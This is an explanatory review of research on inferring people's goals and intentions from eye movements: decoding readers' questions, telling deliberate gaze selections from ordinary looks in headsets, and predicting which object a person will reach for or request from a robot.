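Reading lets researchers test much more specific goals. Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2025) examined whether eye movements can distinguish people looking for particular information from people reading for general understanding. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) later tried to infer the exact question a reader had in mind.

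The data were recordings of 180 adult native English speakers reading paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. Participants saw a question about each paragraph before reading it, then picked one of several answers on the next screen, without being able to go back. Each of the 162 paragraphs had three possible questions, for a total of 486, and 20 people read with each question in mind.

Annotators had marked the passage a reader needs to answer each question. These passages average 32 words, and the paragraphs containing them average 109. Two of the three questions rely on the same passage, and the third relies on a different one. If gaze reveals only which part of the text interests the reader, a program should be able to tell apart questions about different passages but not the two about the same passage.

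The simplest programs failed. One gave more weight to words the reader had looked at longer, combined their meanings into a list of numbers, and chose the question whose numbers were most similar. It got 33.4% right, about the same as guessing. Hadar and colleagues suspect that one person's reading times for one paragraph are too noisy for this approach.

The best program, RoBERTEye-Fixations, is built on a language model called RoBERTa. It receives the paragraph, one candidate question and the sequence of fixations, with each fixation linked to the word it landed on. It scores each candidate this way and picks the one with the highest score. Its overall accuracy was 49.3%. A program without gaze data could not beat 33.3% in this test, because each question had been given to the same number of readers and the text therefore offers no clue to which one a particular reader saw.

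Hadar and colleagues tested the program on new readers of familiar paragraphs, on familiar readers of new paragraphs, and on recordings where both were new:

| Accuracy (%) | New readers | New texts | Both new | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among all three questions | 49.9 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 33.3 |
| Finding the right passage | 70.7 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 55.6 |
| Separating two questions about the same passage | 58.2 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 50.0 |

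The program therefore works nearly as well on people and texts it has never encountered, which is rare among the studies covered so far.

The 55.6% in the second row is the accuracy of random guessing when choosing either of the two questions about the shared passage counts as correct if the reader had one of them. A third of the time, the reader had the question about the other passage, and a random guess is right with probability 1/3. The other two thirds of the time, the reader had one of the pair, and a random guess is right with probability 2/3. The total is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. But a program that ignored the gaze and always chose one of the pair would be right two thirds of the time, and the actual 71% is only about four points higher than that.

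The three-way result shows that the program also recognised many readers who had the question about the other passage. If it had always chosen from the pair and told the two apart with 57% accuracy, it would have identified the exact question only about 38% of the time (2/3 × 0.57), but its actual accuracy was 49%.

Most of this information seems to come from which words the person looked at and in what order. When the researchers removed the details of individual fixations, such as their duration, overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

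When both questions were about the same passage, the program was right 57.3% of the time overall, about seven points above guessing. With both a new reader and a new text, the advantage was not statistically reliable, though that test had far fewer recordings. So gaze seems to reveal slightly more than which passage interests the reader. But the program may still be detecting only where the reader looks, on a finer scale. If one question is about who did something and the other is about when, a reader may look longer at a name for the first and at a date a few words away for the second. The program could use that difference to tell which words mattered without detecting what the reader wanted to know about them.

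The program was also more accurate when readers spent more time on the relevant passage and less on the rest, and when they understood the paragraph better. This is a problem for one proposed use, helping people who have trouble finding information on a web page. They are likely to spend time in the wrong places, which makes their goal harder to infer.

### Writing the question from scratch

Hadar and colleagues also had language models write the reader's question themselves, without three candidates to choose from. They converted the scanpath into text that listed each fixated word with its position, how long the fixation lasted, and whether the eyes then moved forward, moved backward or stayed on the word. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini on this text and tested Gemini 3 Pro without training it.

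A question worded differently from the original is difficult to grade, so one of the five measures works indirectly. A separate program receives the paragraph, the new question and the four possible answers to the real question. If it picks the correct answer, the new question counts as a success. The researchers used only items that this program answers correctly when given the real question, so a perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

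They also ran versions of the models that saw the paragraph but no eye movements:

| Success on the answer test (%) | New readers, text only | New readers, with gaze | New texts, text only | New texts, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.9 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no examples | 63.5 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |

Gaze helps in every row of the table, but by only three to four points on new texts. A language model with no information about the reader already scores more than 60%, because many sensible questions about a short paragraph lead to the same answer. Adding gaze did not reliably change how often Llama chose the right question word, such as "who" or "why", for a new text.

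The models did not have to write questions from scratch to get the higher scores for new readers. Llama and GPT-4o-mini were trained on the same paragraphs and all three questions, so they could reproduce one from training. Gemini's score rose to 80.4% when its instructions included ten examples, but for new readers those examples came from the same paragraph. Ten random examples will usually include all three questions, so the task becomes choosing from a list again. When the examples came from the same reader on other articles, Gemini scored 68.3%.

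For comparison, when the researchers submitted the wrong human-written question about the right passage, it passed the answer test 67.7% of the time. A human-written question about the other passage passed 49% of the time. So on new texts, the best model did about as well as someone who knows which passage interests the reader but asks something else about it.

One paragraph in the study describes the Greek island of Lemnos, including its wild beaches, cultural sites and looming tax increase. For readers whose real question was about the island's main attractions, the models wrote questions that included one about its nightlife and one about the reason for the tax increase. A reading assistant that acted on the tax question would have shown these readers information they did not want.

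### One scanpath and many possible goals

*Gaze-to-text Generation* (Mondal, Samaras and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same idea to pictures. Its model, Gazette, takes a picture and one viewer's scanpath and infers what the viewer was trying to do. The output can be a single word, a description such as "red car on the right", or a question about the picture.

They argue that a single scanpath does not determine the goal, and express this in a simple equation:

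scanpath = f(picture, goal) + U

Here f is the part of the scanpath that the picture and the goal explain, and U is everything specific to the viewer. Both are unknown and there is only one equation, so we can't solve for either, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't tell us what they are. But if several people look at the same picture with the same goal, f stays the same while U varies, so whatever their scanpaths have in common probably comes from the goal.

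The GLAM researchers found some evidence for this assumption in the COCO-Search18 recordings. Scanpaths over the same picture were more similar when people were looking for the same thing than when they were looking for different things.

For each picture and goal in Gazette's training data, GPT-4 receives the goal, all the viewers' scanpaths, and a list of the objects in the picture with their positions. It then writes one sentence about what the scanpaths have in common, for example that most people look at a large parking meter and then move to the car on the right. Gazette learns to produce this sentence from any one of the scanpaths. It also learns to locate the target and count the fixations, but its main training task is to state the goal. After training, it works from a single scanpath.

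Mondal and colleagues compared Gazette with a version trained only to state the goal. The results varied by task:

- **Finding an object while hearing a description of it.** GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10 whether Gazette's description referred to the same object as the real one. The average rose from 5.8 to 6.6 with the extra training.
- **Answering a question about a picture.** The grade for how closely Gazette's question matched the real one rose from 2.1 to 2.8, still near the bottom of the scale.
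- **Searching for an object that is in the picture.** Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 77.3%, about the same as GLAM's.
- **Searching for an object that is missing.** Accuracy stayed at about 44%, better than GLAM's 39%.

The lack of improvement on missing objects fits the theory, because people differ more in where they look when the object isn't there. The longer they search, the more they look around as if they had no task.

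The evidence that pooling viewers caused the other improvements is weaker. On pictures containing the target, adding only the pooled sentences to the training lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 68.6%. The other two exercises gave 74.9% on their own, and adding the pooled sentences to them improved accuracy further. For questions about pictures, the pooled sentences alone worked better than the full combination. GPT-4 knew the goal when it wrote the sentences, so Gazette may have benefited from extra hints about the goal rather than from the pooling. Training Gazette on sentences that GPT-4 writes from one viewer's scanpath could test this.

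Mondal and colleagues do not report how well Gazette does when given the picture without the gaze data. This matters most for the tasks with free-form answers, because a model that has learned how people in these datasets phrase their descriptions can produce a plausible one for any picture with a prominent object. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 6.6 comes from the gaze data. The comparison would be easy to run, and Hadar and colleagues' text-only models show why it is worth making.

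### A system for one person

Training a model on data from several viewers improves its estimate of how people with a certain goal tend to move their eyes. But it doesn't enable the model to separate the goal's effect on a new scanpath from the viewer's own habits. That would require combining data from several viewers when the model is used.

Combining scanpaths from several people who share a goal could make that goal much easier to infer. Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand, and one viewer's scanpath is 1.5 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. The first goal then has a probability of 60%. If five people share the goal and their scanpaths are equally informative and independent, the ratio becomes 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the probability rises to 88%.

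Zhang and Kreiman tried a similar approach with InferNet, using only the error fixations that several searchers had in common. In natural scenes, this raised the share of guesses saved from 13% to 20% after one error fixation and from 22% to 30% after three, but did not improve it after seven.

A newspaper could pool gaze in this way to learn what most readers want from an article. But a person wearing smart glasses in their own kitchen is usually the only one looking at that scene with that goal. The GLAM researchers point out that other people's scanpaths for the same picture and target are usually unavailable in real applications. Pooling would also mislead if the viewers had different goals, and it is hard to work out whose scanpaths to group together before inferring anyone's goal.

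Pooling gaze data from any number of viewers removes only the differences between people. If two goals lead everyone to look at the same things, pooling won't distinguish the goals. Two questions about the same passage come close to this.

A system that serves one person could instead collect more data about that person and learn to discount their habits. This made little difference in the reading study. The program chose the right question for a new text 49.0% of the time when it had data on the reader's eye movements from other articles, and 47.8% of the time when it had no earlier data on the reader, a difference within the margin of error.

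## Telling a deliberate selection from an ordinary look

In the search and reading studies, a wrong guess had no consequences because the program only had to name the person's goal afterwards. An interface that people control with their eyes has to act on its guess almost at once, and a wrong guess may close a window that the person was only reading. The interface has only two possibilities to distinguish, which are whether or not the person means to select what they are looking at.

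*The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991) calls this problem the Midas touch, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food. Jacob had first described it in a 1990 conference paper. In test displays at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where Jacob worked, people could select ships on a map by looking at them. This felt powerful at first, but before long "you cannot look anywhere without issuing a command". A mouse doesn't have this problem, because people don't need it to see the screen. Jacob thought the two kinds of look were impossible to tell apart in general, and searched for designs that avoid the problem in particular cases.

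### Waiting longer

The oldest way to tell a deliberate selection from an ordinary look is to set a dwell time, which is how long gaze must rest on a target before the interface treats the look as a command. A short dwell time makes the interface fast, but many ordinary fixations last long enough to trigger a selection. Lengthening it prevents some of these false selections but slows every deliberate one.

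Jacob set the dwell time according to how easily a mistake could be undone. Looking at a ship brought up information about it in a separate window, and looking at another ship replaced that information instantly, so a wrong selection did no harm. A dwell time of 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well for this. Menu commands were harder to undo. Jacob tried a dwell time of one second for them, because people need time to read an unfamiliar item before deciding on it. But people rarely keep their eyes on one spot for that long, so choosing a command required an unnatural stare. Jacob found it more convenient to have the user look at the command and press a button.

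Even a five-second dwell time can fail if someone stares at a target while thinking about something else, as Isomoto, Yamanaka and Shizuki (2022) point out in *Dwell Selection with ML-based Intent Prediction Using Only Gaze Data*. They also had 24 students each watch short films for ten minutes, with nothing on the screen to select. The students' gaze stayed almost still for at least 600 milliseconds 10,586 times, or about 44 times a minute per student. In the doctoral thesis *Study on Eye-Behavior-Based Intent Detection for Dwell Selection*, Isomoto (2023) wrote that 30 years of research had not solved the Midas touch problem and that dwell time alone was unlikely to solve it.

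### Adding a classifier

Isomoto and colleagues' system works in two stages. The first is a stricter kind of dwell detection, in which gaze must stay on the target for 600 milliseconds and scatter by less than 0.3 degrees. If a look passes, a classifier uses the preceding two seconds of gaze data to estimate the probability that the person meant to select something. The interface acts only if that probability is above a threshold.

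To train the classifier, they needed looks whose purpose they knew. The same 24 students did five tasks:

- **Letters:** typing the date, their name and similar details on an on-screen keyboard.
- **Words:** finding an item in a three-level menu, such as Japan under Asia under Country.
- **Sentences:** choosing the right meaning of an idiom from 18 options.
- **Images:** choosing the picture that fits a description from 40 options.
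- **Films:** watching, with nothing to select.

In the first four tasks, the students reported whether they had meant to make each selection. The share of unintended selections was under 1% for letters, where people knew what they wanted and where it was, and 41% for sentences, where they had to read and think. The researchers counted every long look at a film as unintended.

The classifier's 127 features describe how the gaze position and pupil size changed over the two seconds, whether the eyes turned towards or away from each other (as they do when a person refocuses at a different distance), and the duration, length and speed of fixations and saccades. Most features are changes rather than raw values, because raw pupil size, for example, depends on the person and the lighting.

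Isomoto and colleagues report performance as an area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of deliberate looks a classifier accepts against the share of ordinary looks it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen deliberate look a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

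The overall AUC was 0.903, so the classifier would rank such a pair correctly about nine times out of ten. The AUC was 0.898 on new people and 0.880 on recordings with a sampling rate that was missing from the training data. Two of the three sampling rates came from the same model of eye tracker, so this last result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a very different device, although the paper describes it as independence from the eye tracker.

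New tasks were a much bigger problem. When the researchers trained the classifier without one of the tasks and tested it on that task, the average AUC fell to 0.601. For the sentence task it was 0.443, which is worse than guessing.

The mix of training data may help explain this. The four selection tasks produced 4,740 deliberate looks and only 756 ordinary ones, so the researchers added looks from the films until the two groups were about equal. Roughly five out of six ordinary looks came from people watching films, while none of the deliberate ones did. A classifier can score well on this mixture partly by distinguishing film watching from menu use. The deliberate looks were also unusually distinctive, because the researchers told the students to pick a point on the target, such as a dog's nose, and hold their gaze on it.

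### Why a good classifier can still be wrong most of the time

An AUC does not depend on how common deliberate looks are, but the experience of using the interface does. Suppose that only 5% of someone's long looks are meant as selections. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 long looks, 50 are deliberate and the classifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted looks that were deliberate:

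P(deliberate | accepted) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

So only about 32% of the selections the classifier makes are intended. This is still much better than dwell time alone, which would make a selection on all 1,000 looks and be right 5% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, the classifier would have to wrongly accept no more than about 0.5% of ordinary looks.

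If half of the long looks were deliberate, as in Isomoto and colleagues' balanced data, the same classifier would be right 90% of the time. Results on balanced data can therefore look far better than results in everyday use, particularly on smart glasses, whose wearers spend most of the day looking at things they don't want to select.

Isomoto and colleagues also ran a live test, which shows the effect of the base rate quite well. Twelve students, half of them new, explored a dictionary-like page of text, pictures and films for ten minutes with each version of the system. The results for targets that they had to search for or read were:

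| Version | Selections that were unwanted |
|---|---|
| 600-millisecond dwell time | 88.6% |
| Also requiring steady gaze | 64.2% |
| Also using the classifier | 24.0% |

The second row implies that about 36% of the looks reaching the classifier were deliberate. In the earlier data, at the threshold used in the live test, the classifier had accepted about 70% of deliberate looks and 10% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, about 20% of selections should then be unwanted, close to the measured 24%. The classifier therefore seems to have worked about as well on the new page as on the old tasks. This is better than the result for left-out tasks would suggest, though the page contained the same kinds of material as the old tasks.

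However, the classifier probably also rejected about three in ten deliberate looks. Users rated this version the most usable overall but found it less consistent than the version without the classifier. For targets whose location users already knew, such as keys and icons, the three versions did not differ reliably in unwanted selections.

### Using the state of a game

In *Supporting Gaze-Based Interaction in a Visually Rich and Dynamic Environment*, Shevtsova, Yashin and colleagues (2025) suspect that Isomoto and colleagues' performance figures are too high. When people find what they were searching for, they tend to look at it longer and their pupils widen, whether or not they intend to select it. A classifier trained on search tasks may therefore detect that a person has found the target, which would not help much when someone is comparing options or planning.

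They tested their own system on a game called EyeLines. Players use only their eyes to move coloured balls around a 7 × 7 board and form lines of one colour. Looking at a ball for 500 milliseconds selects it, and then looking at an empty square moves it there. Players have to study the board to plan a move, so they often look at a ball for a long time without wanting to select it.

Fifteen people played on two days and could select whatever they liked. The researchers didn't ask them about their intentions, because a question after every look would have disrupted the game. Instead, they counted a selection as intentional if the player moved the ball immediately afterward, and as spontaneous otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it mislabels a selection when a player chooses a ball on purpose and then changes their mind.

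The system combines two classifiers. One uses small details of the gaze, such as how much it scatters, the tiny jumps the eye makes during a fixation, and its distance from the nearest ball. The other estimates from the board alone how likely the player is to choose that ball, for example because moving it would complete a line. This second estimate acts roughly like a Bayesian prior, but the system averages the two probabilities instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule would. If the average is high, the system selects the ball at once, and if it is low, it ignores the look. About 30% of looks fell in between, and for these the system selected the ball only if the player kept looking for 700 milliseconds.

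On the second day, the share of unintended selections was nearly three times lower with the classifiers than with the 500-millisecond dwell time alone. With the classifiers, players made about as many intentional moves per minute, needed fewer actions to clear each ball, and lasted longer before the board filled up. On recorded data, the combined classifiers did better than either one alone.

Some of the improvement may come from waiting longer rather than from recognising intention. The system waited longer in uncertain cases, which prevents some false selections by itself. Testing a version that waited 700 milliseconds for a random 30% of looks would show how much of the improvement came from the longer wait. The classifiers were also trained on each player's own games from the first day, so the study does not show how well they would work for someone new.

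Using game context makes the system quicker to accept moves that players usually make, so it is less responsive to someone with an unusual plan. Most people put up with the same bias in keyboards that predict the next letter, but here it means the system's inferences partly reflect what people in general would want in that position.

### Recent tests in headsets

Two studies from 2026 tried to detect the intentions of people wearing headsets. Severitt, Castner and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality*, treated a false selection as an anomaly. They trained a neural network to compress and then reconstruct the pattern of eye speed from 200 milliseconds before to 200 milliseconds after each correct selection. If the network reconstructs a new pattern badly, the system treats the pattern as unusual and cancels the selection.

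In an analysis of 37 people playing a game where they had to find a letter C among many Os, the median number of wrong selections fell from 22 to 1 with a dwell time of 400 milliseconds. The median score more than doubled, although the scoring favoured caution because a wrong choice lost more points than a right one could gain.

The system also cancelled about 21% of correct selections in the live test, although the researchers had set the threshold to reject only 5% of correct selections in the training data. Most players still found the system helpful, perhaps because they were already looking at the target and could select it again straight away.

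Some of the benefit may again come from waiting. The system decides 200 milliseconds after the selection, and a player who was only checking an O may have looked away by then. A simple 600-millisecond dwell time would avoid many of the same errors, but the study did not compare the system with one.

Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation Before Action*, removed duration as a clue. Their 28 participants looked at icons in a mixed-reality headset, which shows digital objects over a view of the real room. Before each icon appeared, they were instructed either to select it or just to observe it, and both tasks required a look of 750 milliseconds. A cap with 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

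The best classifier distinguished deliberate selections from ordinary looks with 78% accuracy on average when the researchers trained it separately for each person. On new people, the best result was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 69% figure is safer because each person seems to have done the selecting and observing in separate blocks, so a classifier trained on one person could partly pick up slow changes in the recording between blocks. The signal may also reflect what people expected to happen next, because only selecting an icon opened an app or changed the display. An accuracy of 69% is far too low for an interface in which most looks are ordinary, and few people would be willing to wear the required electrode cap just to open apps.

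### Asking for a pinch

Commercial headsets mostly avoid having to infer whether a look is a deliberate selection. On Apple's Vision Pro, people select a button by looking at it and tapping two fingers together (*Design hover interactions for visionOS*, a 2025 Apple talk for developers). The pinch signals the intention to select, essentially as Jacob's button did.

A person can pinch to show when they want to select something, but the system still has to work out what, and their eyes may already have moved on. Apple's talk gives an example from the grid of open tabs in its web browser. If the close button appears only when someone looks at a tab, their eyes jump to the button, and the pinch they meant to open the tab closes it instead. The eyes tend to move before the hand, which helps researchers predict reaches but here leads to the wrong selection. Apple suggests fading the button in slowly,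 and only halfway until the person looks directly at it.

Apple lets people trigger some actions by gaze alone when mistakes would do little harm. Looking near the edge of a page can scroll it, and video controls stay visible while someone is looking at them. In visionOS 27, the headset software Apple announced in June 2026, notifications expand when people look at them, according to UploadVR's *visionOS 27 Is A Much Bigger Update Than Apple's Keynote Suggested* (2026). Jacob recommended short dwell times for these same kinds of harmless, reversible actions.

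Apple (2026) says people will be able to start a conversation with Siri, its new AI assistant, by looking at it and speaking. Siri can also use gaze to work out which object a question refers to, according to Engadget's *visionOS 27 brings the new Siri to Apple's headset* (2026). In both cases, speech shows that the look is deliberate, as a pinch otherwise would. If someone looks at a lamp and asks how old it is, the question makes the intention clear, and gaze is needed only to identify what "it" refers to.

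### What apps learn about gaze

Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) states that the Vision Pro does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. According to the developer talk, an app specifies how a button should look normally and when someone looks at it, and the operating system switches between the two without notifying the app. A photo app's download button can therefore show the file size when someone looks at it, but the app can't start the download until they pinch. UploadVR reports that web apps using the headset's 3D mode also receive a line indicating where the person is looking, but only during a pinch.

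Apps therefore receive people's selections but not the options they considered and passed over. Apple's stated reason, quoted by AppleInsider, is that what we look at and for how long "may reveal our thought process". Tech Policy Press' *Where You Look Is Personal* contrasts Apple's policy with that of Meta's Quest Pro headset, where apps can receive gaze data with the user's permission.

The restriction also prevents outside developers from building a classifier like Isomoto and colleagues' for the Vision Pro, because that classifier needs two seconds of continuous gaze data. This matters most to people who can't pinch. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, the developer of a communication app for people who need to control it with their eyes alone reports trying several methods, none of which returned gaze coordinates.

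These users depend on what Apple builds into visionOS. It already offers selection by dwell time, and UploadVR reports that visionOS 27 will also let people drive certain power wheelchairs with their eyes. A mistake while driving can cause injury, and drivers have to look at kerbs to avoid them.

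## Predicting which object a person will reach for or ask for

Gaze predicts the next object someone will handle much better than it predicts most other goals, but only a short time ahead. To pick up a kettle, for example, a person has to know where the handle is, and they usually look at it just before they reach. A long look at a screen is weak evidence of what someone will do next, because people can read a menu or watch a film without touching anything.

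### The eyes arrive before the hand

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (1999), Land, Mennie and Rusted filmed three people making tea in a small university kitchen. A head-mounted camera recorded the scene and one eye, and a second camera across the room recorded what the person did. The researchers went through about 36,000 video frames one by one and identified 137 actions, each centred on a single object such as the kettle or its lid.

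On average, the eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign that the hand was moving towards it. The eyes moved on to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hand had finished with the current one. While people were handling things, fewer than 5% of their fixations landed on anything irrelevant. If the next object was in another part of the room, the body began to turn even earlier, about 0.6 seconds before the eyes got there. The turn can be used to detect that a new step is starting, but gaze is a more specific cue to which object the person will use.

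Land and Hayhoe (2001), in *In what ways do eye movements contribute to everyday activities?*, compared two studies of people preparing food and found that in both, people usually looked at an object before reaching for it. Gaze led by somewhat less when students made sandwiches, probably because they were sitting down and only had to move their arms. In another sandwich experiment, half of the objects on the table were irrelevant to the task, such as pliers and sticky tape. These made up 52% of the objects the four participants looked at before they started, but only 18% while they were making the sandwich.

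The eyes usually lead the hand by 0.5 to 1 second, according to Belardinelli, but the lead can be much shorter. Land and colleagues mention experiments with single pointing and reaching movements in which it was under 0.2 seconds, and at one point in their own recordings it disappeared. A participant had just filled the kettle when someone pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. He turned back, looked at the water and began to take the lid off, all within 0.1 seconds. If this single episode is typical, gaze gives little warning of sudden changes of plan, which is when a robot working beside someone would most need it.

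Not every look at an object comes just before a reach. Land and colleagues could assign about a third of the fixations on objects to one of four functions: noting where something was for later, directing the hand, guiding one object towards another (such as a lid towards a kettle), or checking something like the water level. A glance at the milk may mean that someone is about to pick it up or will want it in two minutes. Belardinelli concludes that the short time by which gaze leads the hand hardly helps with predicting distal intentions, and goals several actions away need a different approach.

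### Guessing the next sandwich ingredient

People also look at things before asking someone for them. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015) sat each of 13 pairs of strangers at a table with 23 toy sandwich ingredients. One person, the customer, asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing. The other, the worker, put each one on the bread. Then they swapped roles. Both wore eye-tracking glasses.

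The researchers recorded 334 requests and kept the 276 that had no more than 40% of their gaze data missing. They tried to predict each request from where the customer had looked before speaking. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time with 23 ingredients on the table, rising to 11% when only 9 were left.

A very simple rule, choosing the last ingredient the customer looked at, was right 65% of the time. To improve on it, Huang and colleagues trained a support vector machine on four features of each ingredient the customer had looked at:

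- how many times they glanced at it
- how long the first glance lasted
- how long all the glances lasted in total
- whether it was the last ingredient they looked at

The total time was the most informative feature, followed by whether the ingredient was the last one, the number of glances and the length of the first glance. The support vector machine estimates the probability that each ingredient is the one the customer will request. Huang and colleagues scored these estimates in several ways:

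| Method and measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last ingredient looked at | 65.2% |
| Support vector machine, always naming the most probable ingredient | 76.4% |
| Support vector machine, answering only above a probability of 0.5: all requests | 61.5% |
| The same, counting only the requests it answered | 86.4% |
| Support vector machine, labelling each ingredient as requested or not | 89.0% |

The fair comparison is between the 76% and the simple rule's 65%, since both methods had to name one ingredient for every request. The 86% leaves out the 29% of requests that the cautious version didn't answer.

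The 89% measures an easier task, because the program also gets credit for each ingredient it correctly labels as not requested. Suppose a customer looks at five ingredients and asks for one. A program that labels all five "not requested" is right about four, or 80%, but misses the one the customer wants.

The correct predictions came an average of 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke, about halfway through the 3.8 seconds of looking that preceded a request. Huang and colleagues measured this lead time from the last change in the prediction, which a working system could identify only in hindsight. At that moment, the estimated probability averaged only 0.36 for predictions that turned out to be right and 0.28 for those that were wrong. By the time the customer spoke, the averages had risen to 0.75 and 0.43. A system can therefore seldom make an early prediction with a high estimated probability.

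The version that always gave an answer was wrong about 62 requests. In 23 of these, the tracker recorded no look at the requested ingredient. Some of these customers had probably made up their minds during an earlier request, which no method that relies only on the latest looks can detect. In other cases, the customer's looks were split between two or more ingredients, or the customer looked longer at an ingredient they didn't choose, possibly while deciding against it.

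Some customers looked at an ingredient, then at the worker, then back at the ingredient, as if to point it out. Part of the program's accuracy may therefore come from deliberate signals, which a person cooking alone has no reason to give. Belardinelli adds that the customers used their eyes only to choose. Someone also spreading butter has to look at the knife and the bread, and those looks would cause wrong predictions.

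### A robot that moves before the order

Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave these predictions to a robot arm that served smoothies. Each of 24 people ordered two drinks by choosing five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of 12. For one drink, the robot waited for each spoken request. For the other, it used the person's gaze to get a head start:

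1. Eye-tracking glasses record where the person is looking, and software works out which fruit is there.
2. The support vector machine, trained on the sandwich recordings, estimates which fruit the person will request. The system combines its predictions from the last half second and gives more weight to the newest ones.
3. If the probability is at least 0.36, the robot plans a movement towards that fruit. If it is at least 0.43, the robot carries out part of the movement, and it goes further when the probability is higher.
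4. The robot does not grasp anything until the person speaks. If they ask for a different fruit, it stops and plans a new path.

The predictions were right for 67 of 120 requests, or 56%. This was a harder test than the one with the sandwiches, because both the people and the task were new. The software also made mistakes about where people were looking. In a check before the orders, participants named the fruit they were looking at, and the software identified it correctly only 81% of the time. In 26 of the 53 wrong predictions, the software had not registered any look at the fruit the person then requested.

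Even so, the robot grasped the fruit an average of 2.5 seconds sooner than when it waited for the request. The table shows how this depended on the prediction (the figure for neighbouring fruits follows from the published averages):

| Robot's behaviour | Requests | Average time from request to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the request | 120 | 8.8 seconds |
| Predicted the right fruit | 67 | 5.4 seconds |
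| Predicted a neighbouring fruit | 27 | about 6.8 seconds |
| Predicted a fruit further away, or made no prediction | 26 | 8.1 seconds |

On average, then, the robot lost no time when it guessed wrong. About half of the wrong guesses still took the arm close to the right fruit. Even the worst guesses were slightly faster than waiting, perhaps because the arm had already left its resting position, but 26 requests are too few to be sure.

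An accuracy of 56% was good enough here because the robot put off grasping the fruit, the one step that would have been slow to undo. If it had grasped each fruit as soon as it had a prediction, it would often have had to put the fruit back. An order was also always coming, so the robot never had to work out whether the person wanted anything. The same accuracy would be terrible for an interface that closes windows.

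Eight participants said they preferred the robot that moved early, mostly because it was faster. Two preferred the other version. One found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what they wanted, and the other had seen the robot set off in the wrong direction.

Another participant said the arm moved towards what they were looking at "before I even made a decision". The robot was acting on an option the person was still considering, before there was any intention to infer. An arm already moving towards the mango might also lead someone to order mango. This would make the predictions look more accurate than they are, and the experiment could not measure this effect.

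### Whether someone will act, and on which object

Because a robot in a home can't assume that a request is coming, it first has to work out whether the person wants to do anything with the object they are looking at, which is the Midas touch problem again. *MIDAS* (Festor, Shafti and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 16 people who sat at a table with a banana, a bottle, a bowl, a cup, a doughnut and an orange. A recorded voice told them either to manipulate an object, such as picking up the banana and putting it back, or to inspect objects to answer a question, such as whether the bottle or the bowl was heavier. In nearly half of the manipulation trials, they only had to imagine the action.

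MIDAS is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in order and can learn how they change over time. It only distinguishes manipulation from inspection. The 13,679 trials were evenly divided between the two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using gaze and the target object's position, MIDAS was right 91.9% of the time when the researchers split the trials at random. On new people, the best version reached 91.1%, so the result does not depend on knowing a person's habits. A simpler model that used only where on the object people looked reached 53%, which suggests that the timing and order of the looks matter.

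The 91.9% can't be compared with the 76% for sandwich ingredients, because MIDAS does not choose among objects. Its two tasks were also easier to tell apart because inspection questions named two or three objects and manipulation instructions only one, so people answering a question had more reason to look back and forth. Festor and colleagues checked for this bias by training classifiers only on the distance between the gaze and the target object, and concluded that it was not significant. But the best of these classifiers were right 73 to 77% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a good part of MIDAS's accuracy may come from the difference in how many objects people had to look at.

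MIDAS was also less accurate with less gaze data. It was right 65% of the time with 0.6 seconds of gaze after the instruction ended, and about 92% of the time with 3.3 seconds. The eyes lead the hand by about half a second, so many people would already have been reaching by 3.3 seconds. The network may therefore partly be recognising an action already under way, for example from head movements, which affect the data because the glasses record gaze relative to the head. Separate scores for the imagined actions, where the hand has no object to reach for, would help to show whether this is happening.

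The other half of the problem is to work out which object the person will pick up. Kratzer, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2020), in *MoGaze*, recorded seven students setting and clearing a table in a room with two shelves, and had usable gaze data for six of them. The students wore motion-capture suits, which track the position of the whole body, and moved plates, cups, a jug and a bowl 1,627 times. The researchers compared four ways to predict the next object during the three seconds before a person grasped it:

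- choose the object nearest to the person's line of gaze
- choose the object nearest to the hand
- use a recurrent neural network trained on body posture
- use a similar network trained on body posture and gaze

The first method, the simple rule, did best. Gaze improved the network, but the network still did worse than the rule, even with gaze and posture together. One possible reason is that the rule is built on the most important fact, that people look at what they are about to pick up, while the network had to learn this from recordings of a few people.

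MIDAS is still needed even though the simple rule works well. Kratzer and colleagues tested the rule just before people picked something up, so one of the objects was always the right answer. If someone is only admiring the plates, the rule will still predict that they will pick one up. A home robot would need one method to detect whether a person intends to pick something up and another to predict which object. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

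### Half a second before the grasp

The rule in the MoGaze study worked best about half a second before the person picked up the object, and then got worse. Kratzer and colleagues explain that once people have planned the grasp, they start looking at other objects. A program that always names the object nearest to the current gaze may therefore name the right object and then switch to a wrong one just before the hand arrives.

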